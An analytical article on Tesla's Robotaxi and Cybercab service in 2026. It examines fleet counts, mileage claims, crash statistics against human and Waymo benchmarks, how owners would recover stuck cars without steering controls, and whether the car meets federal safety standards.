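Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its Robotaxis on 22 January 2026, about seven months after the Austin service opened, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an article in a newsletter critical of the company. Tesla expanded to Dallas and Houston in April, with tiny zones and very few cars. Electrek (2026) cited June figures from Robotaxi Tracker of about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston.

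The fleet grew quickly from September. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reports that the Cybercab reached Dallas, its second city, in November. The other six cities still had only the Model Y, and Tesla said Cybercab rides would begin in Miami on 10 December. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a person still supervises every car.

In early December, Tesla also extended its Austin zone to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. This enlarged the zone by 56%, to 689 square miles, according to the Chinese technology news report *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (IT之家, 2026). Tesla used to stop its Austin service at 11 p.m. but now offers rides around the clock in every city it serves, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). If private cars get the same hours, an owner in Austin could ride to an early flight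 or home from a late concert.

Counts of Tesla's driverless fleet differ. According to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas just before the Cybercab launch. That same week, Condon cited a Robotaxi Tracker count of just over 200 unsupervised cars in Texas and Florida combined. Both figures could be right, because a registered car may be parked or in testing. The tracker relies on public data and sightings, so it can also miss cars.

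| Date in 2026 | What was counted | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston | About 26 | Robotaxi Tracker |
| 22 July | Unsupervised miles | 380,000 | Tesla |
| 2 September | Autonomous Teslas registered in Texas | 420 | State of Texas |
| 3 September | Unsupervised miles | 1 million | Tesla |
| Early September | Unsupervised cars | More than 200 | Robotaxi Tracker |
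| 2 December | Autonomous miles | 10 million | Tesla |
| 2 December | Cars in the fleet | More than 1,300 | Robotaxi Tracker |

### What the 10 million miles include

Tesla announced on 2 December that its Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis had together driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether the total included supervised rides or testing before paid service began.

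Tesla's earlier milestones were more specific because they counted only unsupervised miles. In July, Tesla reported 380,000 of them (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later, the total reached 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). A supervisor can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, so a million supervised miles without a crash may show only that the supervisors were alert.

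The 10 million miles could all have been unsupervised, but only if the fleet's daily mileage grew very fast. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. To reach 10 million by 2 December, the fleet would have needed to average about 127,000 miles a day, more than three times its pace in September. With an average of 700 cars running, each would have had to cover about 180 miles a day, which a busy taxi could do.

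The total would have been easier to reach if Tesla counted miles from its supervised cars in California and from its Austin cars with monitors aboard. Tesla had therefore driven between about 2 million and 10 million driverless miles by December.

### What the crash reports show

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that occur while an automated driving system is in use, including many minor ones. NHTSA publishes the reports, but Tesla's gave few details for most of the Robotaxi service's first year. Tesla had asked NHTSA to redact parts of them as confidential business information, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Waymo and Zoox often gave more detail, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes*.

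Tesla released its descriptions of the crashes in May 2026. EVwire collected the 17 reports from Austin, which cover July 2025 to March 2026, and found an average speed of 5.9 mph. In several cases the Tesla was standing still when another vehicle, a scooter or a pedicab hit it. None of the 17 crashes involved a major injury. But most of the cars had a safety monitor inside, so these reports are weak evidence of how the software performs without one.

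By the end of September, Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes, according to Motorhead. Nineteen happened with a safety monitor in the front seat and 24 without one. If the driverless cars had covered 2 million miles by then, they crashed about once every 83,000 miles. Because 24 crashes is a small sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000.

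Tesla's driverless cars had fewer reported crashes per mile in September than in the previous driverless months combined. Based on the mileage figure in the newsletter Motorhead, they had 18 reported crashes in roughly the first million miles and six in the second, which they drove in September. Motorhead argues that the cars became less safe over the summer, because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the fleet drove almost as far in September as in all the previous driverless months together.

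If the crash rate had stayed the same, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the software may have improved in September. But the calculation uses rounded mileage figures, and late reports could raise September's count. Condon writes that one of NHTSA's investigations concerns Tesla's apparent failure to report crashes promptly.

### How often do people crash?

In February, Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. That was about four times the human crash rate on Tesla's own benchmark and about eight times the rate on one based on NHTSA's standards. Nearly all those miles came before Tesla began removing the human monitors, so the crash rate reflects the software and monitors working together.

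Those ratios imply that human drivers crash about once every 230,000 miles by the first benchmark and once every 460,000 miles by the second. The driverless fleet crashes once every 83,000 miles, which is nearly three times as often as human drivers by the first benchmark and more than five times as often by the second.

Those multiples probably overstate the danger. Tesla has to report contacts that a human driver would rarely report, such as a Model Y touching a parked SUV at 0.4 mph. National averages also include highway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile than city driving. A fair comparison would include only human and robotaxi crashes above the same severity and on similar streets.

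A crash's severity is hard to judge even from its official category. One September crash in Dallas was classified as a minor injury with hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The car had driven over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers later told Tesla that they had sought medical care. The category sounds more serious than the description, though the passenger may have been hurt.

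### The Cybercab's own crashes

The Cybercab had appeared in eight crash reports by mid-November. Loynds writes that four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah, involved test cars with steering wheels, brake pedals and human supervisors.

The milder incidents included a Cybercab hitting a pothole at 5 mph, one being rear-ended, and one crossing a sidewalk and driving off the curb at 3 mph. The rear-end collision may have had little to do with the Cybercab's driving. The sidewalk incident is more worrying despite the low speed, because a pedestrian could have been there.

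Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same eight crashes, says both injury crashes happened at higher speeds with test drivers in the cars, and that none of the four driverless cars was going much above 5 mph. Tesla has not published the Cybercab's mileage separately, so nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate or compare it with the Model Y's.

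### Crashes with a remote driver

In five of Tesla's crashes, an employee was driving the car remotely. Three of these happened after Tesla began removing its safety monitors. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two from August. In Dallas, a remote operator was trying to move a Model Y out from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV when the car touched the SUV. In Austin, another operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

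Crash reports alone are a misleading way to judge remote driving, because a takeover that goes well does not produce one. Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but we would need to know the total number of takeovers to work out how risky the practice is.

The five crashes are better evidence of the software's limits. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took over, according to Motorhead. The newsletter also found that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time. A private Cybercab will presumably encounter similar obstacles, and its owner can't take over the driving.

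### Red lights and a wrong stop

Crash reports don't cover mistakes that cause no collision. Jeremy Clarkson, the British television presenter and columnist, wrote in the *Sunday Times* about riding in a Cybercab. Anderson quotes him as writing that the car "seemingly went through some red lights", and reports his complaint that it would not drop him off in the correct place.

One passenger's account doesn't show how often this happens, and the word "seemingly" means the passenger may have been mistaken about which light applied to the car. But running a red light is a serious error even if no other car is coming. According to Condon, NHTSA is already investigating dozens of incidents in which Teslas using the supervised software ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The Robotaxi software is a modified version of the supervised software, which makes Clarkson's account more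 plausible.

A Robotaxi passenger dropped off in the wrong place can walk the rest of the way, but it would be a bigger problem for an owner if the car made the same mistake at their home or office every day.

Other errors are on video. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that weeks after the Austin service opened in 2025, NHTSA contacted Tesla about clips of robotaxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes footage of a Robotaxi driving through bollards while Tesla was preparing the Cybercab for public roads. Videos show that these errors can happen, but not how often, because people share the strange trips rather than the thousands of uneventful ones.

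### What could 10 million miles prove?

Even if all 10 million miles were driverless and nobody died, that would be very weak evidence about the risk of death.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows why. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−rn). We set that chance to 5% to find the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no deaths. This gives *rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of miles.

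Having no deaths in 10 million miles would be compatible with a death rate up to an upper limit of 3 per 10 million miles, or 30 per 100 million. That limit is 25 times the 2024 US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If only 2 million of the miles were driverless, the limit would rise to 150 deaths per 100 million miles, or 125 times the average.

Tesla's record can't rule out that its cars are 25 times as dangerous as human drivers, but it doesn't show that this is likely. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause 0.12 deaths in 10 million miles, so they would have about an 89% chance of causing none. Even a fleet ten times as deadly would have a 30% chance of causing none. To show with the same confidence that its cars are no deadlier than the US average, Tesla would need about 250 million miles without a death.

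The premise that there were no deaths is also only partly confirmed. Motorhead's count of robotaxi crashes includes injuries but no deaths, but it ends in September, and the fleet may have driven most of its miles in October and November. If the 10 million miles include supervised testing, crashes of test cars count too, and Loynds mentions a 53 mph collision with a passenger car in which injuries are recorded as "unknown".

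People have died in crashes of customers' Teslas with driver assistance on. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 such crashes in July 2026 alone, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers three more that came to light in November, and adds that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records. These deaths should be counted separately from Robotaxi crashes, because the customers' cars had human drivers and went far beyond the Robotaxi zones. But they mean that a clean Robotaxi record wouldn't show that everything Tesla sells under the Full Self-Driving name is safe.

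Ten million miles of driving provide much more evidence about less severe crashes, because they are more common. At the benchmark rate of one crash per 230,000 miles, human drivers would have about 43 crashes over that distance. If Tesla's cars had twice as many under the same definition, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

The same applies to moderately serious crashes. If people have a certain type of crash once every million miles, they have about ten in 10 million miles. A driverless fleet that had none over that distance would almost certainly be safer in that respect, since its rate would be at most 0.3 per million miles by the rule of three. To make this argument, Tesla would have to publish how many of its miles were driverless and describe each crash well enough for others to classify it.

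### How does Waymo compare?

Waymo has far more experience than Tesla. Its cars had driven over 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Kothari, which is at least 20 times Tesla's December total. Waymo had more than 4,000 driverless cars in 14 cities in September, according to Condon, while Tesla had just over 200 in six. Tesla is growing faster than Waymo did at first, when Waymo took ten years to cover 10 million miles.

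Tesla and Waymo have roughly similar numbers of crash reports per mile. Tesla has one report per 83,000 miles. Dividing Waymo's 200 million miles by the 2,700 reports that it and Zoox have filed gives about one per 74,000 miles. The Waymo figure is rough because it includes Zoox's crashes but not Zoox's miles, and because some of Waymo's miles came before 2021.

Even so, a raw crash count is a poor measure of safety. Two companies could have the same crash rate even if one had mostly minor scrapes and the other had more violent crashes. The streets where the cars drive also affect the count. Waymo runs driverless cars in California, where Tesla's still have supervisors, and a car on crowded streets is more likely to be hit while standing still.

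Waymo therefore bases its safety argument on the severity of crashes. In a 2025 analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles, its researchers reported 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its analysis compares the same kinds of crashes in the same places, which addresses the main faults in the comparisons made for Tesla.

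Tesla has offered much less public evidence. In July, its AI chief told investors that the unsupervised fleet had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", Compton reports. Tesla had already reported driverless crashes by then, including one in Houston in May in which a remote operator hit a tree stump, so "notable" must have excluded some collisions. The claim may have been fair if those collisions were all trivial, but outsiders can't compare "notable incidents" with any figure for human drivers.

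Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. Tesla does not yet have comparable evidence, partly because it started later. Its cars may turn out to be just as safe, but its driverless fleet has not driven far enough to show it.

### Why success in Austin doesn't carry over to every road

A good record inside a service area is evidence of how well the software drives on that area's streets. Before opening a zone, a company can find confusing junctions and awkward pickup points, then improve the software or route its cars around them. An owner who could go anywhere would soon reach places where nobody had done this. For example, a car might drive well in Austin for years and still misread an unusual railroad crossing in a small town because it had rarely encountered one.

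In November, Tesla began testing about two dozen Cybercabs around Detroit with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. Its use of test drivers suggests that Tesla does not assume success in one city, such as Austin, is enough to show that the cars can drive safely in another.

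Weather is another reason for caution. The unsupervised cars operate in Texas and Florida, which have heavy rain but little snow, so their record doesn't show how they would perform in a Detroit winter. Low visibility is a particular concern because Tesla relies on cameras. Condon reports that one federal investigation covers crashes of supervised Teslas in fog, sun glare and similar conditions, including a crash that killed a pedestrian. Tesla can pause its own fleet in fog, and it would need to be able to do the same with private cars.

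The Robotaxi fleet's record also reflects help from Tesla employees, who can help a car or drive it remotely when it can't continue. The software could not have completed some passenger trips alone, so it could appear less capable in a private car if help were slower to arrive or unavailable.

These limits matter less for the private Cybercab that Tesla is offering, because that car will also stay inside the zones. The recent expansion around Austin shows that Tesla can extend the software to neighboring suburbs, but it is weaker evidence that the software would work in a town 200 miles away.

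### What has to change before a general release?

Tesla waited for version 15 of its software before expanding the Robotaxi service. Electrek described this version as a complete rewrite and doubted it would be good enough for Tesla to take responsibility for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. The fleet has grown several times over since the Cybercabs began using version 15 in September, which fits Tesla's explanation that the old software was limiting the fleet's growth.

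Before the general release planned for 2027, Tesla still has to get version 15 to drive unsupervised on the computers in customers' cars, which differ from the modified computer in the first Cybercabs. It also has to validate the software wherever it lets those cars drive alone. The software will need to handle more situations without human help, because the number of customer cars could grow much faster than the staff who assist them.

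Validation is especially important for a general release because of its scale. If Tesla sent the software to 300,000 cars, in line with Musk's hopes, and each drove 34 miles a day unsupervised, they would cover about 10 million miles a day, as much as the Robotaxi fleet had covered in total by December.

Suppose the software had a fault that killed one person every 10 million miles on average. The Robotaxi fleet would have a 37% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death that revealed the fault. After a general release, if cars drove 10 million miles a day on the software, the same fault would kill about one person a day.

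A few private Cybercabs in Austin would not create a risk on that scale. If Tesla gives them the same software and support as its own fleet, their owners will face roughly the same risk per mile as Robotaxi passengers on the same streets.

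## What happens when a car without controls gets stuck?

When one of Tesla's own Cybercabs gets stuck, Tesla employees get it moving again. A private owner needs some equivalent, and Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the software for it was the part still unfinished. Levin quotes his estimate of "a week or two", which would have meant 17 December at the latest.

According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Tesla staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and unfinished software would let an owner recover the car. Landymore's article of 7 December does not mention a release of this software, and Musk did not explain how it would work. The owner might steer the car from the touchscreen or a phone, or might only press a button that starts a rescue by Tesla's staff. Steering would make the owner less dependent on how quickly Tesla responds.

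The first few buyers probably need new software because their cars will go to places where robotaxis seldom go, such as home garages and the basements of apartment buildings, where a remote operator may have no signal. The number of cars is unlikely to be the reason, since Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis in early December and ten private cars would add less than 1% to the number its remote staff look after.

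A car can also get stuck without anything breaking. The site that published Landymore's article has reported that a Cybercab got trapped in a hotel parking lot and dropped its passenger off where he had started.

### A covered camera on a narrow street

Suppose a truck splashes mud over one of a Cybercab's cameras on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides.

When a Cybercab detects a connectivity or hardware problem, it flashes its hazard lights at about twice the normal rate and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, according to Tesla's instructions to police and firefighters, quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*. The Autopian welcomes this because many driver-assistance systems stop in a traffic lane when they fail. A private Cybercab would presumably respond the same way as a fleet car, but on a narrow street with no safe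 place to pull over, it could block the road.

Next, someone has to contact Tesla. A Robotaxi passenger can do this from the touchscreen, then get out and order another ride, leaving Tesla to deal with the car. An owner can get out too, but the car blocking the street is still theirs.

The owner should be able to reach someone, since the Autonomy Subscription includes a data connection and roadside assistance, but Muller's list of what it covers does not include remote driving. With roadside assistance, the owner could wait an hour for a tow truck when a remote operator might clear the street in minutes.

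If a muddy camera lens stops the car, the best fix is to wipe it with a cloth. A private car has an advantage here, because its owner has more reason than a Robotaxi passenger to get out and do this. For a Robotaxi, Tesla might have to send an employee. Once the lens is clean, the software could take over again. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) says the car stops driving itself and parks if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt or leaves a door open. It advises responders to keep the door open so that the car doesn't start driving again, which implies that it can do so once the door closes.

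If the lens has cracked, wiping it won't help, and the car needs remote assistance, meaning help from staff elsewhere.

### Remote advice and remote driving

Remote staff can help in two ways. With remote advice, a person answers a question or suggests a route, and the software still steers and brakes. For example, the person might decide whether the car may cross the center line to pass a parked truck. With remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a video link.

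Remote advice is usually safer than remote driving when the connection is poor, because the car can still brake for a pedestrian if the operator's video freezes. But it works only while the software is fit to drive, so it is more useful when the road is confusing than when a camera is broken. Remote driving can help when the software can't drive, but the operator needs a fast connection and a clear view. If the broken camera faces the direction the car must go, the operator may be unable to see the way either.

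Tesla uses remote driving for at least some of its stuck cars, and the five crashes described earlier show that it can go wrong even at very low speeds. Unlike the remote operator, an owner sitting in the car can look out of the windows. In *Tesla Starts Testing Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab On Austin Streets*, Hogan asked in June whether a private owner could move a Cybercab with damaged cameras. He pointed out that companies that run their own robotaxis can control them remotely or fetch them, but a household has no such operation.

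### The joystick on the touchscreen

The Cybercab has a virtual joystick that lets someone inside drive it. Matthew Skrzypczak, a Robotaxi passenger, found it by accident and posted a video on 7 September, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab has a hidden virtual joystick to drive it manually* (2026). When he got in, the touchscreen showed the joystick instead of the usual rider display.

According to TechSpot, one side of the screen held the controls and the other showed the view from the car's cameras. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* infers from the layout that swiping up and down moves the car forward and back, and swiping sideways turns it. Other buttons stop the car and sound the horn. Skrzypczak and another passenger, David Moss, tried the joystick, but neither could make the car move. Tesla therefore seems to have a further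 lock on the joystick, even when the screen displays it.

Tesla employees seem to use the joystick to reposition cars. EVwire's *Here is the virtual joystick on Cybercab's screen* (2026) reports that in Skrzypczak's video, the side cameras still showed images of a Tesla charging station. Someone had probably used the joystick there before the car picked him up.

Police and firefighters may also be able to use it. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* quotes Tesla's advice that a working Cybercab can sometimes be moved "with onboard vehicle controls" if Tesla can't move it remotely. To move a car, responders must contact Tesla's support staff, wear a uniform and be ready to show a badge to a camera beside the door. Owners have no badge, so Tesla would need another way to give them access, perhaps through the phone app that already identifies them. This would be a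 fairly small change to an existing tool and may be what Musk's unfinished software does.

The published accounts of the joystick give no speed limit. ArenaEV describes the car creeping along "at walking speed". Before anyone had seen the joystick, Hogan doubted that a touchscreen could be precise enough for more than parking-lot speeds. The 5 mph figure in Tesla's emergency guide is the speed at which the parking brake comes on when people push the car, not a limit for the joystick.

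ArenaEV objects that a touchscreen gives the driver no feel for the steering or brakes. That would be a serious fault in ordinary driving, but it matters much less when moving a car 30 feet to the curb at walking pace. ArenaEV's stronger objection is that the joystick needs a working screen and computer, so it may fail along with the software it is supposed to replace. The frozen images in Skrzypczak's video also suggest that a person using the joystick shouldn't trust the side cameras. An owner would do well to have someone outside to guide them.

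### Pushing and towing

People may be able to push a stuck car, but Tesla allows this only over a very short distance, to clear the road, and only with help from its support staff. The car must be in neutral and its low-voltage electrical system must have power. Pushing it when it isn't in neutral can overheat the motor and create a risk of electric shock. If the car rolls faster than 5 mph or loses low-voltage power, the parking brake comes on. Someone has to turn the front tires by hand to steer it.

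Two or three people could push a 3,113-pound car along a flat street once it is in neutral. But Tesla wrote the procedure for uniformed responders, so an owner can't assume that support staff will put the car in neutral just so a neighbor can push it.

The last resort is a tow truck. All four tires must be off the ground, because spinning wheels can make the motor generate electricity, and it may overheat or, in rare cases, set fire to nearby parts. Tesla recommends a flatbed truck. Before loading the car, the tow truck operator confirms with Tesla's roadside assistance that it is immobilized. The operator then unscrews the front license plate to reach the tow strap behind it, winches the car aboard and ties down the wheels. If the parking brake won't release, the operator can put skates under the tires.

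Tesla can arrange all this for a fleet car without involving a passenger. The owner of a private car would have to call for help, decide whether to wait with the car, and choose where the truck should take it. If the truck drops the car outside the service area, the car can't drive itself back in.

The remedies need different things to be working. The table assumes that Tesla gives owners access to the joystick.

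| Problem | Remote advice | Remote driving | Joystick | Pushing | Flatbed truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software can't find a way through | Yes | Yes | Yes | A short way | Yes |
| Broken camera | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably | A short way | Yes |
| No data connection | No | No | If it works offline | If the car can shift to neutral | Yes |
| Dead low-voltage battery | No | No | No | No | Yes |

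A flatbed truck can deal with every problem in the table, but only if it can reach the car. A low parking garage ceiling or a narrow street could keep it out.

### When the power or the signal fails

If a Cybercab's low-voltage battery died, its owner would need a 48-volt jump starter or a visit from someone who had one. Tesla warns that 12-volt and 16-volt supplies won't work on the car's 48-volt system. In ordinary cars, a dead low-voltage battery is a common problem that a neighbor with jumper cables can often fix.

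At the same time, the touchscreen goes blank and the parking brake comes on. The emergency door lever still works, but the door is heavy without power and its window may crack. The battery is under the hood, which has no ordinary handle for riders. Tesla's staff can open the hood remotely while the car has power, and if that fails they send a response team. Without power, someone can release the hood latch by connecting a 48-volt supply to a socket on the outside of the car.

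This fault could trap the car in a home garage. Nobody can push it out with the parking brake on, and a flatbed may have trouble getting close enough to use its winch. A private owner should find out before delivery who will bring a 48-volt supply and how long they will take.

Losing the data connection is harder to plan for. MarketScale, a business news site, argues that taking out the driver "also removes the industry's default recovery system". When the automation fails in an ordinary fleet vehicle, a technician or tow operator can often steer and brake by hand. The Cybercab relies heavily on remote support instead, and a network outage can cut that off when it is needed.

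A photo in Potter's article shows a Cybercab with Starlink, a satellite internet service, which could help on streets with poor phone coverage. It would not help in a basement garage, because the antenna needs a view of the sky. If a private Cybercab won't start a trip without a connection, someone who parks underground might be unable to leave home in it. Fleet cars can avoid this problem by waiting for passengers outside.

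### Police and firefighters

Emergency workers need to be able to keep a Cybercab still as well as move it. Tesla warns them that a silent, stationary car may still be ready to drive away. They can ask Tesla staff to immobilize the car by calling a 24-hour support line or by using the microphones and speakers on the pillars behind the doors.

If nobody answers, Tesla tells first responders to "cage" the car by placing obstacles in front, behind and at the sides where its cameras can see them. They should also chock the wheels and hold a door open. To disable the car completely, they can cut a marked cable loop, which disconnects the high-voltage battery from the rest of the car. The owner will then need a tow and a repair.

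Police may not need to do any of this with a car that still works. The Cybercab should pull over when an emergency vehicle follows it with lights and sirens on, and Tesla has designed it to obey clear hand signals and follow a path marked with cones, according to The Autopian. So an officer could wave a working car away from a fire as they would a human driver.

Private ownership makes it less clear whom the officer should talk to. Amazon's Zoox also runs robotaxis without steering wheels, and its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) tells responders to assume that people in the car are riders and not the right contact for the company. In a private Cybercab, the passenger may well be the owner. An officer would naturally ask the owner to move the car, but an owner without the joystick couldn't move it any more than a Zoox rider could.

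Tesla's support line for first responders is part of the Robotaxi service, so Tesla needs to extend it to private cars or set up another. Texas requires companies that carry goods or passengers commercially in automated vehicles to file a plan for dealing with first responders, as TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) explains. That requirement doesn't by itself ensure that police have instructions for a car in private use. However, the doors, cables and battery will be in the same places as in the fleet cars, so officers who know those cars will know most of what they need.

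### The work a depot does

Most fleet maintenance is unrelated to breakdowns, and an owner can easily do some of it. Cleaning the cabin may even be easier for an owner than for a fleet operator, because an owner who can't rent the car out only has to clean up after themselves and perhaps a friend. Musk has complained about what passengers do in Tesla's cars when no driver is watching, and *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) describes the company's search for ways to keep the cabins clean.

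A Cybercab may not drive if its owner lets dirt build up on the cameras, whereas a person can drive an ordinary car that hasn't been washed for months. Wiping the cameras before a trip takes a minute, but people with limited mobility or poor eyesight, who could gain more than most from a car that drives itself, may need help.

The subscription pays for routine maintenance and tires, so an owner doesn't need a workshop, but they still have to notice when something is wrong. An owner might miss a slow tire leak that a depot employee could catch by walking around the car every day. The Cybercab's large wheel covers hide the tire valves, so an owner has to pull off a cover to check the pressure with a hand gauge.

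Crash repairs are a bigger burden. They aren't routine maintenance, so the owner will have to arrange them with an insurer and do without the car in the meantime, whereas Tesla can replace a damaged robotaxi with another from the fleet the same day.

Software updates usually cause little trouble if the owner installs them overnight. A faulty update could leave the car unable to drive in the morning, but Tesla can reduce this risk by testing each version on part of its own fleet before sending it to private cars.

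Charging takes the most time. A fleet car that is low on charge drives to a charging station before it accepts another ride, according to The Autopian. Someone then has to plug it in. The port is low on the rear bumper, and The Autopian suspects Tesla put it there to suit an automatic charging device. The owner of a private car would have to plug it in and wait.

The joystick may also matter at chargers. Images in Skrzypczak's video suggest that Tesla's employees have to reposition cars there. If so, a private Cybercab might sometimes park with its port out of the cable's reach, and the owner would need to move it a few feet without a steering wheel.

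### Getting home when Tesla suspends the service

Tesla could pause unsupervised driving because of fog, a flood or a software fault. If that happens while an owner is at work, the car stays in the office parking lot and the owner has to find another way home. The same problem could also have stopped Tesla's Robotaxis, so those may not be available. In Austin, the owner could call a ride from a company with human drivers. A Robotaxi passenger would also have to find another ride, but wouldn't need to come back for a car the next day.

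A pause of a few hours is an inconvenience similar to those train commuters put up with. A pause in the middle of a trip is worse, because the car has to find somewhere to stop and may leave its owner miles from home. If a pause lasted several weeks, the owner would be unable to use the car during that time, even if it was well maintained.

### How often would an owner need rescuing?

Getting stuck could be an inconvenience or a reason not to own the car, depending on how often it happens and how long each rescue takes. Tesla doesn't publish how many miles its robotaxis drive between requests for help, so the following figures are only illustrative.

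If a private Cybercab traveled 34 miles a day and needed help once every 1,000 miles, its owner would get stuck about once a month. If a remote operator could free the car in three minutes each time, most owners would soon consider it a minor annoyance. If each rescue required a flatbed truck and took two hours, the owner would lose about 25 hours a year and couldn't rely on the car to reach an important appointment. At one request every 10,000 miles, the car would get stuck about every ten months, and many people would tolerate even a two-hour wait, as they do with a flat tire.

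If Tesla offers private owners neither remote driving nor controls of their own, the car would need a tow every time its software failed to handle a minor problem. That would threaten the car's basic usefulness. Cleaning, charging and routine servicing do not, at least for an owner with a fast charger nearby.

If the new software is late, help from the Robotaxi staff could replace it reasonably well for an owner who parks on an open driveway with a good signal. Before paying for the car, someone who parks in a basement should ask Tesla to show them how it gets out.

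## Does the Cybercab meet federal safety standards?

Tesla has certified that the Cybercab meets every federal safety standard that applies to it. NHTSA has been auditing that certification since 3 September 2026 and has not publicly said whether it agrees. On a plain reading, the car fails at least one standard, because the brake standard requires a foot control and the Cybercab has no pedals.

The audit doesn't stop Tesla from delivering cars in the meantime, so it probably won't determine whether anyone can use a private Cybercab in December. It matters more to the owner afterwards, because if NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla may have to recall a car that it can't easily change.

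### How self-certification works

Self-certification has four steps:

1. The manufacturer works out which of the FMVSS apply to its vehicle and satisfies itself, usually through tests and engineering analysis, that the vehicle meets them.
2. It certifies this on a label that it fixes to each vehicle.
3. It sells the vehicle.
4. NHTSA checks some vehicles afterwards, by testing them or by asking the manufacturer for its evidence.

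In the first step, the manufacturer decides which standards are "applicable", which requires legal as well as engineering judgment. That decision is rarely controversial for an ordinary sedan, but it may account for most of the dispute over the Cybercab.

The system relies on two prohibitions. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars anyone from selling a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard, whether or not NHTSA has looked at it. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a company also may not certify a vehicle if, "in exercising reasonable care," it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

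A manufacturer can therefore certify a car honestly and still be wrong. If Tesla misread a standard despite taking reasonable care, it might avoid a penalty, but it would have to recall the cars. A private buyer who sees the label on a Cybercab can conclude only that Tesla believes the car complies.

### The brake pedal and other missing parts

FMVSS 135 covers the brakes of cars and other light vehicles. Much of it concerns performance, such as how quickly a vehicle must stop, but it also has an equipment requirement, quoted in Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control."

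The Cybercab has service brakes, which are the brakes that slow a moving car. The Drive expects it to do most of its slowing with regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car and recovers energy, and to use its mechanical brakes for the rest. Software applies those brakes, so there is no brake pedal. The car could therefore fail the standard because of how its brakes are activated, even if it stopped in half the distance allowed.

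A pedal in a familiar place helps a person brake quickly without looking down. Software doesn't need one, and a passenger could step on it by accident. The rule may therefore make little sense for a driverless car, but Tesla can't change it.

Other standards raise the same difficulty. Mirrors let a driver see what is behind and beside the car, but the Cybercab's software gets that view from cameras. In an ordinary car, straightening the steering wheel switches off the turn signal, because drivers forget to do it themselves. The Cybercab's software can switch off the signal at the right moment, but not through the rotation of a steering wheel, because the car has none.

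*NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026) lists the requirements that NHTSA has asked about. Tesla could meet some of them without adding manual controls, but a display on the touchscreen would still have to satisfy the details of each standard.

| Requirement | What it does for a driver | Could a Cybercab meet it without manual controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning lights and gear display | Show the car's condition and the selected gear | Probably, on the touchscreen |
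| Rearview camera | Shows what is behind the car when reversing | Probably, on the touchscreen |
| Mirrors | Show traffic behind and to the side | Yes, though nobody would need them |
| Turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back | Prevent a signal from staying on | No |
| Foot-operated brake | Lets the driver stop the car | No |

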